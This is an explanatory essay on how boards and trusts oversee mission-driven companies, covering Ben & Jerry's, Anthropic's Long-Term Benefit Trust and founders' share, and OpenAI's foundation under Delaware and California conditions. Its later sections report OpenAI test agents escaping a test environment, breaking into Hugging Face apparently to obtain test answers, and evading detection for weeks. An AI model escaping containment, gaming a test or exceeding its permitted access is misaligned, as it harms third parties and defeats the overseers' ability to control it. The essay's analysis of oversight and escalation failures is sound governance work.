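The open break came over Israel, where the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law prohibits a company from refusing to sell on the basis of location, so Zinger apparently could not drop the settlements and keep selling elsewhere in the country. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a promise to the announcement that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through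 a different arrangement". The independent directors had not wanted that promise, and they told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The purchase agreement tied them to the company's historical social mission, which had centred on issues such as sustainable farming and charity, and the company's articles described that mission as nonpartisan. The directors maintained that their responsibility for the mission covered the decision. Both readings rest on broad wording in the company's documents, and the directors could act on their reading before anyone settled the question.

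Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a very short period, although the company published disappointing results at about the same time. *Harvard Law* (Gioino 2026), a Fortune article about the paper, gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but it is unclear by how much, because neither figure separates the effect of the boycott from everything else that moved the share price. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his departure during the dispute, but the Reuters headline they cite links his exit to the "GSK debacle", a failed bid for the drugmaker GSK's consumer business, and to the arrival of an activist investor.

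The effect on the directors' own aim is easier to see. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. He had previously held a licence with an end date, but the settlement made him the owner of the business and let him continue indefinitely.

The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken these promises. Unilever denied this. By then an arbitrator had found that Unilever acted reasonably in refusing the first groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

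Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate firm, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes.

### Too little or too much

Critics usually argue that mission guardians will do too little. Investors can withhold the next round of funding, founders are hard to replace, and employees with shares want the price to rise, so guardians gradually give in to pressure for profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they think critics have overlooked the danger that guardians will do too much.

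Fried and Reiter argue that a company can tie a manager's pay to profit but cannot reward guardians for achieving a goal such as benefiting humanity, because that goal has no agreed measure. If investors also cannot replace the guardians, little stops them from pursuing a mistaken or personal idea of the mission at great expense. The arrangement clearly fails when guardians harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble" and find at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Harm to investors alone would not prove failure, since guardians who sacrifice profit for the mission are doing what the company appointed them to do.

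Fried and Reiter know of only one other company with the same built-in conflict, Anthropic. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has a controlling trust but no outside investors. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, but the trust and the foundation rely on company profits to fund a school and medical research, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. Unlike the two failures, Anthropic has an *override clause*, which lets a large majority of shareholders end or change the guardians' powers. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and recommend it to investors, though they concede that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. OpenAI has no equivalent, and they believe that its 2025 restructuring left the danger in place.

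### Was the design at fault?

Three companies are very few to generalise from, and only two of them had guardians whom investors could not remove. If each such arrangement had an even chance of ending badly, both would do so one time in four. Fried and Reiter developed their theory after seeing both failures, so those cases are not an independent test of it. They do not claim that guardians always cause harm, and they note that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for two decades. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

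Fried and Reiter's argument fits OpenAI less well than Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's investors nearly lost everything, but by May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion. Damage to safety is also hard to establish. Altman would have remained chief executive if the board had done nothing, so his staying on is not a loss the board caused. The losses to count are the departures of safety-minded directors and researchers. But Toner's seat was already under threat, and Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe. Fried told Gioino that he was judging the directors in retrospect and was not saying that they had done the wrong thing.

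It is also uncertain what OpenAI's directors were trying to achieve. Fried and Reiter infer from press reports that safety was at least part of their motive, whereas WilmerHale concluded that it was not. These views are fairly close, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot oversee safety, even if it has no concerns about a particular product. If the directors' immediate aim was to have a chief executive they could trust, they failed completely.

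A rival explanation is that OpenAI's board had a workable design and used it badly. A good deal of evidence supports this. The directors relied on a memo that nobody had checked, gave Altman no hearing and appointed an interim chief executive who wanted him back. They surprised their largest investor and gave 770 employees almost no explanation. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. A board that had interviewed the people named in the memo, published some of what it found and agreed on a willing successor might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

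But some of these mistakes had reasons. Sutskever, at least, wanted secrecy because he expected Altman to stop the discussions if he learned of them. With notice, Altman could have rallied investors and employees before the vote instead of after it. Better evidence would not have removed the employees' financial interest in OpenAI's success or Microsoft's ability to hire them. Nobody can say how many employees would have signed the letter after a careful explanation, but Murati's demand for a fuller justification suggests that at least some people were open to one.

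Poor preparation probably caused the board's defeat more directly. The design made preparation unusually important because the directors had no legal control over the people and money they needed. Similarly, the directors of Ben & Jerry's could end a licence but could not stop Unilever from giving the licensee a better deal. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that those directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. On this reading, both boards attempted more than they could carry out, which is a different problem from having too much power.

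Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors answerable to people with money at stake. They are probably right, but such directors might have avoided a crisis at OpenAI by leaving Altman alone, whatever he had told them. An override clause similarly protects investors from a reckless board but does not help a board win when it is right about its chief executive. Toner and McCauley drew another lesson from their defeat and argued in 2024 that AI companies should not govern themselves.

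## Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is the third company in Fried and Reiter's comparison. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have not yet fought its investors in public. OpenAI's nonprofit directors controlled the business directly, but Anthropic's trustees sit outside the company's board and act mainly by choosing most of its members. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven of its founders have also held a special share that carries a narrow majority of the votes on most other matters.

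### How the trust works

In 2023 Anthropic justified the trust with an argument about externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public cannot. Even in a public benefit corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust owns Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Because the trustees have a legal duty to care about the public benefit and can replace these directors, the directors have a reason to care about it too.

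Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier advised Open Philanthropy. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner (2026), who read the final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they do so by majority vote after notifying the board's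 nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely.

Only Shah, the chair, remains from the original group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs was appointed in October. The fifth place was empty when Anthropic went public.

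Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain major steps. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found two examples in the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The right to notice doesn't include a veto, so as loops understands it, the trustees would have to rely on their directors to prevent a step they disliked. The trustees' only direct veto over models is the narrow one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

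### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first large investment agreement in 2021, but the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. That year, Anthropic replaced it with the trust, whose trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years, on a schedule tied to time and money raised. Anthropic meant the gradual start to leave room for corrections. Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic* describes a stage at which the trust controlled one of five seats and was due to control three.

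By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four of them. On April 14 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes the company's statement that trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board".

That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him in late October. The trust's three remaining directors were Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Stockholders had elected the other three: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter then in force, loops reports, the chief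 executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months the trust had a right to a majority of the seats, but its three directors could not have won a dispute with Dario Amodei without a vote from Daniela Amodei or Razavi. The trustees could have filled the empty seat at any time.

### The founders' share

Anthropic filed for its share sale on October 26, 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had already reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes, which they had never had before, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, set out five classes of stock:

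| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
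| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trust uses its Class T share to elect four of the seven directors, and the founders have no vote on those seats. The founders can use their Class F share to fill the other three seats and to vote on other general matters, such as shareholder proposals. The trust has no vote on general matters.

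The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that another early employee, Benjamin Mann, is not part of the arrangement, although Anthropic concedes that people often call him a co-founder. Anthropic says it trusts the seven because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

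### Counting the votes

As Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could say no when commercial and safety interests conflict. The founders can in a general shareholder vote, because they would win by at least 50.1% to 49.9% even if every public shareholder voted against them. Their margin would be wider in practice, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares. An investor who bought a tenth of all Class A stock would have just under 5% of the vote. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, by Zinner's figures, but their Class N shares give them no general vote. Issuing more Class A stock would not weaken the founders, since it would only divide the same 49.9% among more shares.

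Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, as Wise notes. Ordinary shareholders can decide an issue only when no such majority forms, because the share's votes then follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if the founders deadlock and Class A holders back a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can direct 50.1% of the vote, so if only three were left, two people could do so. The founders can also sell or give away nearly all their ordinary shares without losing this power. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price of $83 a share, a founder with 240 million shares has a stake worth about $20 billion and would still have about $4 billion after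 fulfilling the pledge, whereas the trustees have no financial stake.

After the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Many companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors in one year. The trust would keep its seats and become the most powerful body in the company.

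On a full board of seven, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. For a decision about a dangerous model, this majority matters more than any shareholder vote, because the board can dismiss the chief executive. But the trust's directors owe their duties to the company and do not take instructions from the trustees. If the other three directors are opposed, the trustees' view prevails only if all four vote for it. If each of the four had a 90% chance of siding with the trustees, independently of the others, all four would do so only about 66% of the time.

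The trustees could later replace a director who disappointed them, though perhaps not before the company had released the model. They also have less freedom over one of their four seats. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one "designated" director, or the removal of that director without cause. The committee can then put the matter to a vote of the company's employees. The trust can therefore fill three seats freely and the founders can fill three, while the seventh normally requires someone acceptable to the trustees and to either the committee or the employees. In a direct conflict between the trust and the founders, this director would probably have the deciding vote. The committee has no say in how the director votes once appointed.

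Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can restrain the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, so Amodei was able to join the committee.

### Who can overrule or end the trust

Anthropic's override clause dates from the trust's creation. The company called the trust an experiment and expected to get some of it wrong. It planned for most changes to need the trustees' agreement, but added the clause as a "failsafe" that allows changes without it. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained board seats. Reports before the share sale put the threshold at 85%.

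It is unclear whether that figure still applies, or which votes now count towards it. In the charter that preceded the share sale, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. That charter let the company convert Class T stock into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On October 22, four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

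After reading the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reached a simpler answer in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The procedure for the designated director fits this description, since a committee that includes a founder can take the trustees' choice to the employees, but it covers only one seat. Blocking an appointment is a much smaller power than abolishing the trust, which the procedure by itself would not let founders and employees do.

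How votes are counted could matter as much as the threshold. If 85% meant 85% of the general shareholder vote, any successful override would need the founders' 50.1% plus another 34.9 points from Class A holders, or about 70% of all Class A votes, so public investors could not remove the trust without the founders. If the count left out the Class F share, investors might be able to act alone, and if it included Class N stock, Amazon and Google would matter a great deal.

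The best argument for Anthropic's design is that investors can override the trust. Fried and Reiter preferred the design to OpenAI's for that reason, as Fortune (2026) explained. The trustees would restrain investors in ordinary times, and investors would restrain reckless trustees. If an override now needs the founders' consent, the founders have taken over much of the investors' role as a check on the trustees. The founders know far more about AI than most shareholders do, but some of them run the company that the trust is supposed to oversee.

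The filing also provides for the possible loss of the Class T stock. Reuters reported that directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. That would preserve a legal duty, but not an independent body that could replace directors who neglected it.

### What the trust has done

The trust's most visible acts are appointments. It chose Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan for Anthropic's board, and almost certainly Liddell, whom loops identifies as a trust appointee by elimination. Narasimhan and Liddell form the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. The trust has also replaced four of its own five original members.

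The Financial Times has linked the trust to Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model. This would be strong evidence of the trust's influence if the trustees talked management out of a wider release, but much weaker evidence if they only endorsed a limit that management had already proposed. The trustees may have persuaded management in private without leaving a record, as Karnofsky may have done on OpenAI's board, but there is no well-documented case in which the trust made Anthropic's management do something it opposed.

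### Is it the right kind of check?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. This criticism has been partly answered, because the trust now has the right to elect four of seven directors and public shareholders cannot outvote it on those seats. That is a real power under any reading of the filing. There is less reassurance that the trust could do anything the founders disliked. It has never had to win a contested board vote in public, and one of its four seats is open to challenge.

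Some of the trustees' weakness is deliberate. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A body that meets only occasionally would run a frontier developer badly, and the struggle at OpenAI is some reason to keep overseers out of operations. But without that authority, the trustees can respond to a bad decision only through other people. They must learn of it and persuade at least four directors, who must then act before the decision becomes irreversible.

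The charge that the trustees are self-selected is true. Anthropic's board chose the first group, and earlier trustees chose each later one. The public, on whose behalf they are supposed to act, has no vote, and neither does any public official. Self-selection protects the trust from investors and managers, who would have reason to appoint friendly trustees, but it does nothing to correct a group that drifts from its purpose or stops paying attention. The long vacancy on the board is a small example, since no outsider could make the trustees fill it. Publishing the full trust agreement, as loops urged, would at least let outsiders judge whether the trustees were using their powers.

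Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports this. The first group included Christiano, who had spent years working on how to control advanced AI, while the present four are best known for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee made a career in AI. But Ngo's argument that competence under stress matters more than prior concern about AI would favour people like Bernanke, who led a central bank through a financial crisis. Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products safe before it can sell them. Such people may be good at recognising when managers are rationalising a risk, but they are less well placed to notice a flaw in the technical evidence managers give them.

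The structure protects Anthropic best against investors who press for profit at the expense of safety, the danger its founders worried about from the start. It offers less protection if the founders misjudge a risk, because their share, their board seats and their closeness to the staff strengthen their position against the trust. If the founders and the trustees make the same mistake, nobody else inside the company has the votes to stop them.

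## OpenAI's foundation and the conditions set by two states

Anthropic's leaders designed their own system of oversight, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated many of the terms on which a private board now oversees OpenAI. That board runs the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and no government official appoints its members. The arrangement mixes private oversight with public regulation. It faced a serious test in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked another company.

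### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue negligent directors, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and scattered to sue. American states give that job to their attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in 2015, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

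California has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes the office responsible for supervising charitable trusts, protecting their assets and ensuring they follow their founding documents.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. Under the plan that OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit worked on causes such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over the business, because they supervise charities and not PBCs, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025)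 points out. The statement was written by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who had campaigned against the plan.

Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to change its plans, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings then hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the new plan. In late October both attorneys general agreed not to object to it, subject to conditions.

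Both sides had bargaining power. The attorneys general could have asked a court to block the restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article from the day of the announcement, reports that OpenAI's executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Sam Altman said he had assured Bonta that it would not leave if sued. California's memorandum opens with OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue, and its first term keeps the headquarters in the state. Bonta's office therefore had reasons unrelated to AI safety to want a deal. Even so, the two attorneys general obtained far more control for the nonprofit than OpenAI had first offered.

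### What the terms require

The foundation alone appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, while Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors. The foundation can also remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On the eight-member board OpenAI had in October 2025, that limit would be two directors, and the foundation would choose their replacements.

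The foundation then held 26% of the common stock. If every share carried one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the foundation. Their power to dismiss directors is therefore weak for now, but it would grow if OpenAI issued new shares and the foundation's stake shrank. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

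The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. On other questions they may still balance profit against the mission, like the directors of any other PBC. Not For Private Gain regretted that the stricter duty does not explicitly cover areas such as lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict. Even where the duty applies, directors must still judge what the mission requires. A director who favours a risky release could sincerely argue that it requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

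The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. It took its present form in September 2024, when Altman left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. It does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. A contract between the foundation and the company also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum bases the committee's detailed powers on a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal.

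Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee, said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). The states mainly made those powers harder to take away. The committee must remain part of the foundation, and the foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

Two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board. One is the committee's chair, who may still attend all of the company board's meetings and receives the information its members regularly get. The foundation had a year from the restructuring to have the second in place. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their different duties to each.

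The foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one foundation committee must be available twice a year.

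An attorney general who objects to a proposal cannot veto it and must persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court. The 21 days' notice at least allows time to ask for a court order before the deal closes. These duties mostly concern changes to the corporate structure. None of them requires OpenAI to tell the attorney general promptly about a dangerous model or an accident during testing.

### The same people on both boards

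When the terms took effect, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the foundation used its power to dismiss the company's directors, eight people would therefore largely be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that nonprofit control would mean almost nothing if these directors were loyal mainly to the company. In that case, the power to choose the company's board would chiefly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

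The terms require a majority of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies. Obsolete argued that four of the eight directors plausibly did not. Altman is an employee, and watchdog groups had documented possible conflicts of interest involving Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. These possible conflicts do not prove that any of the three has put those business interests first.

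The foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth, because it will receive additional shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this reward could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The foundation's conflict of interest differs from a private investor's because it would spend its gains on charitable work, but its directors could still persuade themselves that a faster launch would help humanity both directly and by funding more charity.

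Directors who sit on both boards should learn of the company's plans in the ordinary course of their work, whereas OpenAI's earlier board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. A completely separate foundation board might be more independent but less informed. Kolter attends the company's meetings without being one of its directors, which is a sensible attempt to combine independence with access to information, though it relies on one person.

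Another former employee, Todor Markov, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He noted that the attorneys general can enforce the directors' legal duty to the foundation's mission. In principle, they could act if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Those reasons would be hard to prove, since a committee that gave in to commercial pressure can look much like one that honestly misjudged a risk. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require a written record of the committee's reasoning at the time of each important decision. It also asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff, because part-time directors could not realistically supervise thousands of employees alone.

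### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, less than two months before the deadline for a second separate director, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He has a vote there and on the Safety and Security Committee, but is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment therefore appears to meet the condition, at least as Delaware described it. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, he would not count, but the word may mean a director in office at the deadline.

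Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a now standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is much better equipped than most directors to notice flaws in the technical evidence managers present. In 2025 the committee consisted of Kolter and three directors who also sat on the company's board. If those three are still members, Christiano and Kolter have two of the five votes and need one more for a majority.

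He also works for the US government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself as an adviser from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal matters because a director of OpenAI's parent should not be evaluating its competitors' models either. But it also means the government loses his help with evaluations, for which he is unusually well qualified. It is less clear from the footnote whether he can work on general standards, which would affect OpenAI as well as other developers.

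### The July 2026 attack

By the time Christiano joined, the committee was already dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to show their full abilities. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Up to 700 agents took part, according to The Irish Times (*Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack*, 2026). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

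*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the fullest account of who at the company knew what:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
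|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff link it to the cyber tests and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents' activity has crashed an internal service | Incident responders find that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume after repairs | Leaders of incident response do not yet grasp how agents are communicating |
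| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI has not yet detected the break-in |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it with the attack | Investigators, who inform Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident | The public learns of OpenAI's role |

On this account, OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in. The most important decision was probably the one on-call staff had to make on June 27. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

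Senior managers may have had a more general warning. The New York Times reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the newspaper's summary. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. The newspaper saw messages, so the report is more than hearsay, but a complaint about monitoring does not show that executives knew agents had escaped.

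Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their work cannot explain why staff let the earlier signals pass. In October it became public that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in the investigation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about the dismissals, and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a committee of part-time directors depends on safety staff to tell it what is going wrong.

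### What the committee did

OpenAI (2026), in its first disclosure of the attack, said the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review. Managers were regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions on research systems. These restrictions slowed the company's research. OpenAI planned to take the completed review to the committee and to its internal Safety Advisory Group. It deactivated the research model that had driven most of the attack but did not attribute that decision to the committee.

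All of this happened after the damage. OpenAI's public accounts do not establish whether anyone told the committee about the sighting in May, the alert in June or the compromised service in early July. They therefore do not justify blaming the committee for knowing and doing nothing, or crediting it with stopping anything.

The committee's best-known power was of little use here, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The October 2025 terms also let the committee oversee safety practices in model development, and its right to approve the company's safety-related actions might have been broad enough to stop a test. But it could use that right only if someone told it about the problem in time.

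The committee can't read every security alert, and most are presumably trivial, but it could require staff to report any escape from a test environment to its chair within a day. Under such a rule, Kolter would have learned of the May sighting more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. He might have reached the same conclusion as the on-call staff did in June, but he would have had the authority and independence to question it. The committee's job includes reviewing the company's safety processes, so it shares responsibility for how staff escalate warnings, even if it never heard about these.

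How OpenAI classified the problem may also have mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. Engineers can fix a security flaw and restart a test, as they did in early July. But if the model itself tends to look for a way out, fixing one flaw leaves the larger danger in place, and someone more senior should decide whether to restart.

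### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, a little over a year after agreeing to the restructuring, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

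Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims OpenAI broke its internal policies and put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to tell from that number how serious each case was, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack is the most severe activity of its kind it has found.

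OpenAI's own timeline partly supports the claim of foreseeability. Agents had reached the internet in May, and some had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that episode to the July attack. In OpenAI's favour, the agents escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw, after engineers had repaired the ones they knew about. A court could find that a further escape was foreseeable even though that flaw was not.

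The complaint and OpenAI's August report differ on how the company learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the report, OpenAI wrote that it detected suspicious activity on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day, although on July 16 Hugging Face had already announced an attack by an unidentified agent. The difference matters for judging whether OpenAI's monitoring failed completely or detected the problem too late.

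OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Similar problems at other developers make the challenge look less specific to OpenAI, but they do not rebut the allegation that it ignored warnings about its own tests.

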